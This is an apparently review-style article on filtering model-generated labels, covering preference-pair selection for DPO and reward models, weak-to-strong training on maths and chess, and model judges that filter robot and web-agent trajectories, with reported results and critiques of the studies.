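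Using reliability estimates instead of equal votes raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from 12% to 29%, and Huang and colleagues discarded all ties. The results were slightly better on all three measures, although the method also changed some of the remaining labels. Disagreement between annotators seems to have revealed doubtful pairs that their own confidence ratings missed. Weighting the remaining pairs, as the full method does, improved the results a little further.

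In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, on a model's activations for 500 pairs of answers with known preferences, then used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs. Accuracy was 75–80% on one dataset but only about 58–62% on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Filtering by the probe's confidence raised precision only marginally, so they kept every pair. On HH-RLHF and one other dataset, the probe's errors were concentrated in pairs of answers with similar lengths, where Galatolo and Beloucif judged the preference to be most subjective. The most confident errors had no obvious pattern.

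Part of the problem may be that precision was measured against noisy recorded labels. Two annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. If their errors are random and independent, each is right about 75% of the time, so even a perfect labeller would match only about 75% of the recorded labels. A filter that raised true precision by 10 points would then appear to raise it by about 5.

Keeping every pair was a reasonable choice if the filter could not find the errors. Galatolo and Beloucif found that students trained with DPO on the 50,000 probe labels did as well as students trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 of the original human labels. The break-even rule treats 50,000 labels at 60% accuracy as equivalent to 2,000 correct ones. The close match is probably partly luck, since the human labels are noisy too, but it suggests that halving the set without making it cleaner would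 have made the students noticeably worse.

### Doubtful labels and wrong labels

A second reward model can check whether a label marks the better answer as preferred, which the filter in the controlled experiment did not do. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) scored existing preference pairs with a strong reward model and trained a small Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time. People had labeled the summary and HH-RLHF pairs, and language models had labeled the UltraFeedback pairs. The win rates were based on GPT-4's judgments.

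| Training pairs | Summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| Random 2,000 | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward model strongly agrees with label | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model nearly indifferent | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model strongly disagrees with label | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |

In all three datasets, the pairs with strong disagreement produced the worst student, well below the one trained on near-ties. A filter based only on the size of the gap would have kept the pairs with strong disagreement. Checking the gap's direction can also find random flips, as long as the reward model doesn't make the same errors.

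On summaries, a random 2,000 pairs beat the full set by 10 points, so about 10 points of the filter's 30-point gain came from using less data and only about 20 from choosing better pairs. On HH-RLHF, the filter did no better than a random subset, and both did clearly worse than the full set. Deng and colleagues think the reward model was judging unfamiliar kinds of preference there. They got more consistent results by combining the reward model's gaps with the implicit reward gaps of a small model trained on a sample of the data, and dropping a pair if either gap was low.

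The exact cutoff may matter less than which answer is labeled as better. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum difference between two answers' ratings from one point to five cut the training pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest at a cutoff of three points, so most of the pairs were apparently redundant. However, the experiment had no unfiltered run, and the stricter cutoffs also changed the mix of answers and the number of training steps.

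### Why uncertain pairs can also be the useful ones

Three pairs of answers could all get a confidence of 0.55. In the first, two summaries are equally good, so the label is nearly random. In the second, the labeller narrowly prefers a fluent summary that leaves out the main point, so the label is wrong. In the third, two solutions to a maths problem differ only by a sign error near the end, and the labeller chooses the right one. Dropping the first pair loses little and dropping the second helps, but dropping the third removes an example of a distinction that the student may not yet be able to make. Whether the filter helps depends on how many of the uncertain pairs are of each kind, and the confidence score alone doesn't distinguish them.

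When the labels come from a more trustworthy source than the confidence score, it can make sense to keep the uncertain pairs. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make one quality, such as factual accuracy, better or worse. They labeled each pair according to how the answer had been changed, because a deliberately damaged answer should lose to the original. They dropped the new pairs that an existing reward model got right with at least 80% confidence, and kept those it got wrong or got right with lower confidence. Gao and colleagues used the same threshold to keep the high-confidence pairs.

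Both choices make sense. Low confidence in the controlled experiment was a sign that the label might be wrong, but in the work by Srivastava and colleagues the existing reward model's confidence had no influence on the label, so low confidence was a sign that the model had something to learn. Their final reward model, built on Gemma 2 9B, scored 87.8% on a standard benchmark, compared with 81.2% for one trained on the original data alone. Their method also added pairs labelled as ties, so this gain does not measure the effect of the filter alone. They kept all the original preference pairs and never tried this rule on labels of doubtful quality.

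The same pair can also be useful for one student and not for another. Deng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on different selections of 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The base version reached a length-controlled win rate of 16.6% when trained on pairs with a large reward gap and 13.9% when trained on pairs of very similar answers. The version already trained to follow instructions did better with similar answers (28.2%) than with large gaps (26.3%). Neither selection beat training on all the pairs, which gave 17.3% for the base version and 28.6% for the other. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore criticises earlier selection methods for treating quality as a property of the data alone.

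Whether filtering helps also depends on the training method. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that DPO worked less well on UltraFeedback pairs with small rating gaps than on the same number of pairs with large gaps. But small-gap pairs improved the student when it learned to imitate the preferred answer instead of comparing the two. The preferred answer in a near-tie can still be good, even if the label is weak evidence of which answer is better. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, object to filtering for a similar reason, since a mislabeled pair becomes a good example once its label is reversed.

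Some of the disagreement over which pairs to keep arises because "margin" refers to two different measurements. One is the gap between an outside reward model's scores for the two answers, and a large gap suggests that the label is right. The other is the gap in the student's implicit rewards, which measures how far the student already prefers the labelled answer. If that gap is large, the student may have little left to learn from the pair. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that the two measurements often conflict on the same pair. They found that selecting pairs with a large outside gap and a small student gap worked better than using either measurement alone.

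Papers disagree about how to use the implicit gap to select pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes keeping the pairs with the smallest gap, while Deng and colleagues favour pairs with a large one. In their tests, selecting by a large implicit gap alone gave 92.3% on HH-RLHF, the best of any selection, but only 30.8% on summaries, well below a random subset. A small gap can mean that the student has not yet learned a real difference between the answers or that there is none to learn, and a large gap can mean that the label is wrong and the student has the same mistaken preference.

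## Does filtering help when a weaker model labels data for a stronger one?

Filtering can help a strong model learn from a weaker one when many of the labels are wrong. The benefit shrinks as the labels improve, and a strict filter can make the strong model less accurate than no filter. In a 2025 experiment on contest mathematics, a moderate filter raised one strong model's accuracy from 27% to 34%, while the strictest filter lowered it to 23%. The strictest filter kept the most accurate labels, but mostly for the easier questions.

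### A small model in place of a human supervisor

In *weak-to-strong training*, the labeller is less capable than the student. Developers normally want the best labeller available, but in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) chose a weak one to study how people might supervise AI models more capable than themselves. Developers train AI models partly on people's judgements of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody will be able to check it reliably. Burns and colleagues had no model that far beyond people to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the more capable AI.

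1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Its score is the *ceiling*.

The usual measure of success compares the three scores:

performance gap recovered = (student − labeller) ÷ (ceiling − labeller)

In one test, the labeller was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was 56.6% accurate. A stronger network reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, or 42%. On this scale, 0% means the stronger network did no better than its labeller, and 100% means it did as well as with correct labels.

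On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model labelled its training data. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons the comparison with human supervisors may be too optimistic. Large models have learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they may imitate people's mistakes more easily than those of a small model. That writing also contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, but a model more capable than people would have no such examples to learn from.

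### An early test of a strict cut

Burns and colleagues also tried confidence filtering in preliminary experiments on language tasks and chess puzzles, keeping only the most confident 5–20% of the labels in each class. Filtering helped when label accuracy was around 60%, but not once it reached 70–80%. The labels were mostly well calibrated.

For two classes, the break-even rule for random noise predicts a similar result. If 60% of the labels are correct, keeping a fifth of them helps as long as more than about 72% of the kept labels are correct. If 70% are correct to begin with, about 95% of the kept labels must be correct. If more than about 72% are correct to begin with, keeping only a fifth cannot help, even if every kept label is correct. The close match is probably partly luck, since the labeller's errors were not random, but it suggests that the cuts were too strict for the better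 labels.

The kind of error mattered as well as the number. Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels that had the same accuracy but different mistakes. Students could largely overcome random errors, but they learned errors that followed a simple pattern. In an extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question that stated the labeller's answer. The share of the gap that the student recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing, because the student could match every label by copying.

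### Ten solutions to each maths question

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of filtering cutoffs. The labellers were Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, and the students were the largest models in the same families, with 70 and 67 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder contest problems).

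The labeller wrote ten step-by-step solutions to each question. The label was the most common final answer, with its reasoning, and the confidence score was self-consistency, the share of the ten solutions that gave that answer. Shi and colleagues trained students on the questions whose scores reached a given threshold.

| Threshold | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
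| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 79.4% | 27.2% | 68.7% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 34.4% | 71.1% | 16.4% |
| 90% | 80.1% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 78.2% | 22.6% | 67.6% | – |
| *Labeller* | 74.8% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 11.4% |
| *Ceiling* | 80.4% | 33.2% | 75.7% | 19.6% |

On GSM8K, filtering raised the Llama 3 student's accuracy from 75.20% to 80.28%. The share of the gap recovered between the labeller's accuracy and the ceiling rose from 7% to 99%. This second increase looks larger because the gap was only 5.6 points, so each point of accuracy added about 18 points of recovery.

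Most of the gain on GSM8K had already appeared at the loosest threshold, 30%, but dropping low-confidence labels may not explain all of it. The unfiltered students seem to have learned from single solutions, while the filtered ones learned from the majority answer among ten, and a majority vote makes labels more accurate even without dropping any. Shi and colleagues also removed badly formatted solutions at this stage. The Llama 3 results on MATH are better evidence that dropping low-confidence labels helps. A threshold of 30% gave no improvement over the unfiltered data, and accuracy then climbed to 34.4% as the threshold rose to 70%. (The paper's text gives the unfiltered score as 18.2%, but the results table has 27.2%, which matches the reported recovery of 36%.) None of the comparisons includes a random subset of the same size, so the separate effect of having less data is unknown.

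The best threshold differed greatly between labellers. For DeepSeek on MATH it was 30%, and every threshold from 60% upwards did worse than no filter. The DeepSeek labeller solved only 11.4% of the MATH test questions, so it probably gave the same answer seven times out of ten on very few questions, and the stricter thresholds would have left little training data. The MATH scores come from 500 test questions, but thresholds of 30%, 40% and 50% ranked in the same order on a larger test of about 5,000 questions, with 30% best.

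### Cleaner labels on easier questions

Label accuracy kept rising with the threshold, even at thresholds where the students got worse, so wrong labels cannot explain the decline. Stricter thresholds left fewer questions and also changed the mix. As the threshold rose, the mean difficulty of the kept questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on MATH's scale of 1 (easiest) to 5, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%.

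Losing the hard questions is especially harmful in weak-to-strong training, because a stronger student has the most room to outperform the labeller on questions the labeller can't answer.

Shi and colleagues could not separate the effect of easier questions from the effect of fewer questions, but Burns and colleagues had done so in 2023. They trained models only on correct labels and varied the difficulty of the examples while keeping their number fixed. They defined an example's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that could reliably get it right. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, although large models often did well with easy examples alone.

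In their chess experiment, each puzzle has a rating based on how often human players solve it. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in their training data. On puzzles rated above 2000, however, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. A developer who checks only the average score could miss the lack of improvement on hard puzzles.

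One way to limit this problem is to control the mix of examples. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge single steps in biological reasoning, using labels from several weaker judges. They sort the steps into four groups by whether the judges agree on the step itself and whether they agree on similar steps. An ordinary filter would keep the steps with agreement on both counts. Chan and colleagues report that training mainly on these steps, or mainly on steps with agreement on neither count, holds the model back. Their method instead picks examples one at a time, each time favouring the group furthest below a quarter of the data.

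### Giving the discarded questions new labels

Shi and colleagues tried to bring back the hard questions by relabelling them. The student trained on the filtered data was usually better than its labeller. They had this student answer each discarded question repeatedly, kept the answers it gave consistently and added them to the filtered set. They then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined data, whose mix of difficulty and topics was again close to the original.

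| | Best with filter only | Best with relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 34.4% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 21.2% | 21.8% |

These gains are small, amounting to three or four questions out of 500 on MATH. The table probably overstates them, because each figure in the last column is the best of 13 to 16 threshold combinations, selected by score on the test questions. Of the five relabelled sets built from the best Llama 3 cut on MATH, only one improved the student.

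The larger MATH test gives better evidence for relabelling, which improved the DeepSeek student there in nine of ten combinations. It helped most after filtering at a 50% threshold, which had been too strict for this labeller, and raised accuracy from 16.8% to as much as 20.5%. Relabelling therefore seems most useful when the filter has been too strict.

The new labels also needed filtering. With a first threshold of 60% on GSM8K, adding only the consistent new answers raised the Llama 3 student's accuracy from 80.07% to 81.50%, while adding all of them lowered it to 78.84%. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other first thresholds, and adding all the new answers never helped.

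Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replace doubtful labels without dropping any questions. They train the student to predict whether it already knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter labeller and a 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy rose on all three test sets:

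| Training | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Weak labels, plus training to predict what the student knows | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

The middle row shows that changing the labels accounts for only part of the gain. The student learned to predict which questions it could answer correctly by training on science questions from another dataset, where it could compare its answers with the correct ones. On SciQ and BoolQ, this extra training alone produced most of the improvement. The predictions were also unreliable on questions unlike those in the training data, with an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on GSM8K, which is no better than guessing.

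### The same number of labels, chosen in different ways

Every cut Shi and colleagues tried changed both the quality and the number of labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues held the number fixed, so any difference between students came from the choice of labels. They compared several confidence scores with a learned one, which they call a *trust function*. It is a classifier, here a small neural network, trained on questions with known answers. Its input is the labeller's activations at the last token of its answer.

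For their main test, they trained this network on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and used it to score labels on five other multiple-choice datasets. OLMo2-1B labelled the data for the two OLMo2 students, and Qwen3-0.6B labelled it for the Qwen3 student. The table shows average accuracy.

| How they chose the labels | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 65.1% | 73.8% | 79.4% |
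| At random | 69.3% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Plain confidence | 69.2% | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Confidence after five worked examples | 72.0% | 77.9% | 86.5% |
| Two labellers agree | 70.9% | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Separate reward model | 68.8% | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| Learned score | 73.7% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| *Correct labels* | 73.8% | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Plain confidence, the average log-probability of the labeller's answer, did no better than choosing labels at random. Putting five worked examples in the prompt made confidence much more useful, as with Flamingo in the Playhouse. The learned score did best, and students trained on the labels it selected were about as accurate as students trained on the same number of correct labels.

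No student in this comparison trained on all the labels, so the results show that some ways of choosing a subset are much better than others, but not that any subset beats using everything. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used the correct answers to set the size of each subset, keeping as many labels as the labeller had got right, up to 2,000 per dataset. A developer without correct answers would have to estimate this number.

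Overlap between datasets may also explain part of the learned score's lead. With OLMo2-1B as the labeller, the learned score's AUC was at least 0.996 on three of the five datasets (the two ARC sets of science questions and OpenBookQA), but only 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations. Uzunoğlu and colleagues credit the strong results to the size of MMLU's training set, about 100,000 questions. But the training set of that size distributed with MMLU is drawn largely from older benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA, so the network may have learned from some of the questions it later scored.

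On SciQ and Social IQa alone, the OLMo2-7B student averaged 74.0% with random labels, 74.9% with confidence after five examples, 75.1% with the learned score and 75.6% with correct labels. The order is the same, but the learned score's advantage over the improved confidence score shrinks to 0.2 percentage points.

The maths results do not depend on MMLU. Gemma 3 1B labelled about 7,500 MATH problems, and Llama 3.1 8B learned from 500 of them by reinforcement learning. The student scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on randomly chosen labels, and 41.3% after training on the most confident ones. Training on labels chosen with the learned score raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with correct labels.

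Differences between selection methods were smaller when Qwen3-1.7B labelled harder problems for Qwen3-4B. On AIME questions, the student scored 10.9% before training, 19.6% after training on randomly selected labels, 20.7% with labels selected by plain confidence, and 22.0% with labels selected by the learned score. Earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve at maths even when the rewards are wrong, so the student's improvement may have depended little on the labels being correct. Selecting labels with a specialised 72-billion-parameter reward model worked slightly better than the learned score for this student (23.3%), but slightly worse for a larger one.

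### Easier puzzles or better labels?

In chess, the learned score favoured easier puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether its success came from the cleaner labels or the easier puzzles. For a control, they randomly chose puzzles with the same spread of ratings as those the score selected. In another test, they kept the selected puzzles but replaced the labeller's moves with the official solutions. All the students below are Qwen3 models trained on 50,000 puzzles.

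| Puzzles | Moves from | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Labeller | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random, with matched difficulty | Labeller | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Selected by learned score | Labeller | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Selected by learned score | Official solutions | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random | Official solutions | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

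Easier puzzles explain most of the gain for the smallest student and about a third of it for the 4B student. For the two largest students, easier puzzles slightly hurt performance, but selecting by the learned score still added 4 to 6 points. Something other than difficulty must have helped them. Cleaner labels are the obvious candidate, since about 95% of the selected moves matched the official solution.

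Replacing the remaining 5% with official solutions did not help any of the students. Many of the replaced moves differed from the official solutions but were not really mistakes. Chess software often rated the labeller's move stronger than the official one, and about two thirds of these moves led to a winning checkmate.

The 14B student even scored about 4 points higher after training on the selected puzzles than after training on random puzzles with official solutions. Label errors cannot explain this, because the advantage remained when both groups had official solutions. The selection must have favoured puzzles that were more useful for this student, though the 4B and 8B students showed no such benefit. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the selected puzzles pushed the student's parameters in more consistent directions during training, which may be part of the reason.

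Before training, the students solved essentially no chess puzzles, often because they did not produce a valid move. Much of what they learned from any of these datasets was probably how to write an answer, so the differences between rows are more informative than the total improvement.

Filtering also helped when models were trained in a chain, where each student labelled data for a larger one. In a chain that began with Qwen3-0.6B and filtered with the learned score at each step, the 14B student reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from Qwen3-0.6B. A chain with random selection reached 39.1%.

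### The price of a learned score

A trust function needs labelled examples, but weak-to-strong training is supposed to work without them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that the examples can come from a related dataset where correct answers are plentiful. In chess, the trust function's AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A developer who can have experts check a thousand labels could therefore get a useful score.

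However, the examples must resemble the new task. A trust function trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. This is a serious limit for the use that Burns and colleagues had in mind, because if people cannot judge a future model's work, they cannot label it correctly either, and a score trained on simpler tasks may not work on it.

Some correct labels may be needed in any case. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that when choosing among several weak labellers, unlabelled data alone cannot determine how much a student would gain from each. The number of correct labels needed to make the choice depends on how many labellers there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's internal representation. A small set of correct labels could therefore be enough even when the student is very large.

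## Does filtering help when a model labels or judges an agent's behaviour?

Filtering has improved most agents trained on model-labelled behaviour. In a robot experiment, raising the confidence threshold for model-chosen instructions increased the success rate from 40% to 60%. In a web experiment, dropping the attempts that a model marked as failures increased the success rate from 37.0% to 41.5%. But models approve many failed attempts, and a confidence threshold removes only some of these mistakes.

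### Describing and judging

A model can label a recording of an agent in two ways. It can describe what the agent did, as Flamingo did in the Playhouse, and the description becomes the instruction for that recording. It can also act as a *judge*, deciding whether the agent carried out its instruction, so that the developer can train on the successes and drop the rest.

A judge can approve an attempt that failed (a false success) or reject one that worked (a missed success). *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge counted this as a purchase. Behavioural cloning treats every recorded action as correct, so a student model trained on this recording learns to stop before paying. If the judge had rejected an attempt that did buy the cereal,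 the student would only have lost one training example.

For this reason, Lù and colleagues rate judges mainly by precision, the share of approved attempts that succeeded. Recall, the share of successful attempts that the judge approves, affects how many attempts the developer has to collect.

False successes are not always so much more harmful than missed successes. Most of the steps in the cereal recording were good, so a student can still learn something from a false success. Missed successes waste data, and they can also hurt training if they leave the student with too few hard tasks.

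### Robot instructions above a confidence threshold

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, tested several ways of choosing descriptions for a robot. They had 80,000 recordings of people operating a robot by remote control in an office kitchen, each with one of 551 fixed commands. They wanted the robot to follow freer instructions, such as ones that mention the can on the left. Their method, DIAL, works as follows:

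1. People describe 2,800 of the recordings, giving two descriptions for each.
2. The researchers use these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.
3. CLIP compares the first and last frames of every recording with 18,719 candidate instructions, which came from people and from GPT-3.
4. A selection rule decides which instructions to attach to each recording.
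5. The robot learns by behavioural cloning from the original commands, the human descriptions and the new instructions together.

One selection rule attaches a fixed number of instructions to every recording. The other converts CLIP's scores for all the candidate instructions into probabilities that add up to 1, then attaches every instruction with a probability of at least p. At p = 0.2, a recording can get anywhere from zero to five new instructions.

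The table shows each robot's success in 80 attempts at instructions it had not seen in training. The fourth column is a calculation that assumes the original commands and human descriptions were all correct.

| Selection rule | Instructions added | Correct among those added | Wrong among all training labels | Robot success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0 | – | 0% | 42.5% |
| Best 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 15% | 50.0% |
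| Best 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 26% | 48.8% |
| Best 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 39% | 35.0% |
| p = 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 23% | 40.0% |
| p = 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 10% | 60.0% |
| p = 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 4% | 56.3% |

The middle threshold did best, although the strictest gave more accurate labels. The two differed by only three attempts out of 80, so they may be equally good. The loosest setting of each rule did slightly worse than adding no instructions. Among the robots with added instructions, success mostly fell as the share of wrong labels in the whole training set rose.

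Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 removed about 90,000 instructions. The reported accuracies imply that 59% of these were correct, yet removing them raised success by 20 points. Losing a correct instruction may have done little harm because the recording stayed in the training data with its original command. In the Playhouse, by contrast, dropping a label meant dropping the whole recording.

Attaching the single best instruction to each recording gave almost the same label accuracy as using a threshold of p = 0.2, but the threshold led to a success rate 10 points higher with half as many labels. This comparison is weak because the accuracy of the single best instruction comes from only 50 sampled recordings and the difference in success is eight attempts. Still, attaching a fixed number of instructions gives every recording a label, even when no candidate fits.

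A strict threshold can also remove good labels when several instructions fit a recording. If four phrasings describe it equally well, CLIP gives each a probability of at most 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 drops all four. A low probability can therefore mean either that no instruction fits well or that several do.

### Answers of "nothing" and "unsure"

Newer vision-language models can write the instruction themselves, and the developer can allow them to decline. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* uses one model both to describe and to judge, while a robot learns by trial and error. The robot attempts each instruction several times, usually eight, and the training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

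advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the robot learns nothing from them. The hindsight method is meant to produce a training signal from such groups, and from any other group with an average reward below 0.8.

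1. The model watches a randomly chosen failed attempt and writes an instruction that matches what the robot did. If the gripper touched no object, it answers "Nothing" and the method discards the attempt.
2. The model then checks every attempt in the group against the new instruction. It answers yes, no or unsure, for a reward of 1, 0 or 0.5.
3. The robot trains on the group under the new instruction, alongside its ordinary training.

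A "nothing" label removes an example, while an "unsure" label only reduces its influence. For example, suppose a success earns a reward of 1, an unsure attempt 0.5 and a failure 0. In a group with one success, one unsure attempt and six failures, the average reward is 0.19, so the unsure attempt is still above average and gets about 38% as much credit as the success.

The researchers removed the "Nothing" and "unsure" options in turn on LIBERO-PRO Goal, one of four sets of simulated tasks, and each removal reduced the benefit of relabelling. Without "Nothing", attempts in which the robot had done nothing useful became examples of success. Without "unsure", the model had to give a definite verdict on ambiguous videos. Omitting the prompt's list of objects in the scene also reduced the benefit, because the instructions became less consistent and less closely tied to the scene.

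Another test shows how much success depends on accurate descriptions. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions between groups but left the attempts and rewards unchanged, success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%.

The method also worked on a real robot arm that had to put a green container in a bowl. Success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 training attempts, compared with 22% for ordinary GRPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the percentages match 18 and 7 successes in 32 test attempts. The experiment tested relabelling as a whole, so it does not show how much the options to decline contributed.

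### Training only on approved attempts

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) measured the effect of adding a judge while keeping the task fixed. Gemini 3 Pro invented 3,000 tasks on copies of six kinds of website, attempted them, and judged its own attempts, approving 2,322. The student, a much smaller open model called Qwen3.5-9B, was tested on 381 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses the same websites.

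| Training data | Attempts | WebArena success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original student) | 0 | 31.0% |
| Some approved attempts | 715 | 37.0% |
| More approved attempts | 1,430 | 40.2% |
| All approved attempts | 2,322 | 41.5% |
| All attempts, approved or not | 2,999 | 37.0% |

Adding the 677 rejected attempts lowered success as much as removing 1,607 approved ones. Success fell as the number of approved attempts fell, so the filter's gain cannot have come from training on less data. The gain of 4.5 points is only 17 tasks, though, and part of it could be chance.

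The paper reports 40% more training data for the unfiltered student, but 2,999 is only 29% more than 2,322. The 40% may refer to individual steps, since failed attempts tend to be longer.

The student trained on everything still did 6 points better than the original. More than three quarters of its examples were approved, and many of the rejected ones probably contained useful steps.

This filter uses the judge's verdict and ignores its confidence, so the quality of the verdict matters a great deal. The developer doesn't choose what fraction of attempts to keep, because the judge approves every attempt it considers successful. Lù and Reddy gave the judge, but not the agent, hints about what a successful result should look like. Without the hints, the judge changed its verdict on 21.3% of the attempts. A student trained on 600 attempts approved without hints scored 35.4%, compared with 37.8%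 for one trained on 600 approved with them. Lù and Reddy did not measure how many of the approved attempts had actually failed.

Filters that use automatic checks instead of a model's verdict have given similar gains. *CLI-Universe* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks by typing commands. The model scored 33.4 on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on the 6,000 attempts that passed every test, and 28.2 after training on all 10,000.

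*AgentTuning* (2023), an early example, filtered recordings by the reward each attempt had earned, and for most tasks kept only attempts with a perfect reward. For Mind2Web, a set of web tasks that were hard even for GPT-4, it lowered the threshold to two thirds of the full reward, because a stricter rule would have left too few examples. Filtering raised a small model's average score from 1.34 to 1.96 on the kinds of task it had trained on, and from 0.47 to 0.65 on others.

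A filter can do little when almost every attempt succeeds. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) gave a strong model step-by-step plans that people had corrected. Only 11 of the model's 768 attempts failed, so removing those 11 left the training data almost unchanged.

### Does a judge's confidence help?

Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, filtered by the judge's confidence as well as its verdict. Their judge states a probability r that the agent completed the task, and they convert it into a confidence:

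confidence = 2 × |r − 0.5|

A probability of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0, while a probability of either 0 or 1 gives a confidence of 1. A high-confidence label can therefore mark a success or a failure, so a developer who wants training data has to keep only the successes labelled with high confidence.

The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with human verdicts on 81.7% of all attempts and on 93.1% of those where its stated confidence was 1. Its confidence was therefore useful, unlike that of some of the models discussed earlier. But the training data would be less clean than the 93.1% suggests, because that figure includes correct rejections, which the student never trains on, and most attempts at these tasks failed. Of the attempts that the judge approved with full confidence, 87% had succeeded, so about one in eight of the examples kept for training would still be failed attempts.

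Trabucco and colleagues then ran an agent on about 150,000 websites, with one task per site. The judge approved 16.7% of the attempts with full confidence. The researchers also required that the judge rate the agent as on the right track with full confidence, that the agent take at least three actions, and that the attempt have no server errors or blocked pages. This left 7,463 attempts, or about 5%.

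They held back 500 of these for testing and mixed the rest with human demonstrations. With only 32 human actions, the added data raised the rate of correct steps on Mind2Web by a relative 89.5%. With 256 human actions, the gain was 12.1%. With all the human data, adding the filtered attempts made little difference on the standard tests but more than doubled the rate of correct steps on the 500 held-back attempts. That last test favours the added data, because the same agent and filter produced both. All these comparisons are with training on human data alone, so they show that the filtered attempts were useful but not how much the filter improved them.

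### How many failures get through?

In the most thorough early test of model judges for web agents, Lù and colleagues had experts review 1,302 attempts by four agents on five benchmarks, then compared the experts' verdicts with those of 12 judges. None of the judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge approved were failures according to the experts.

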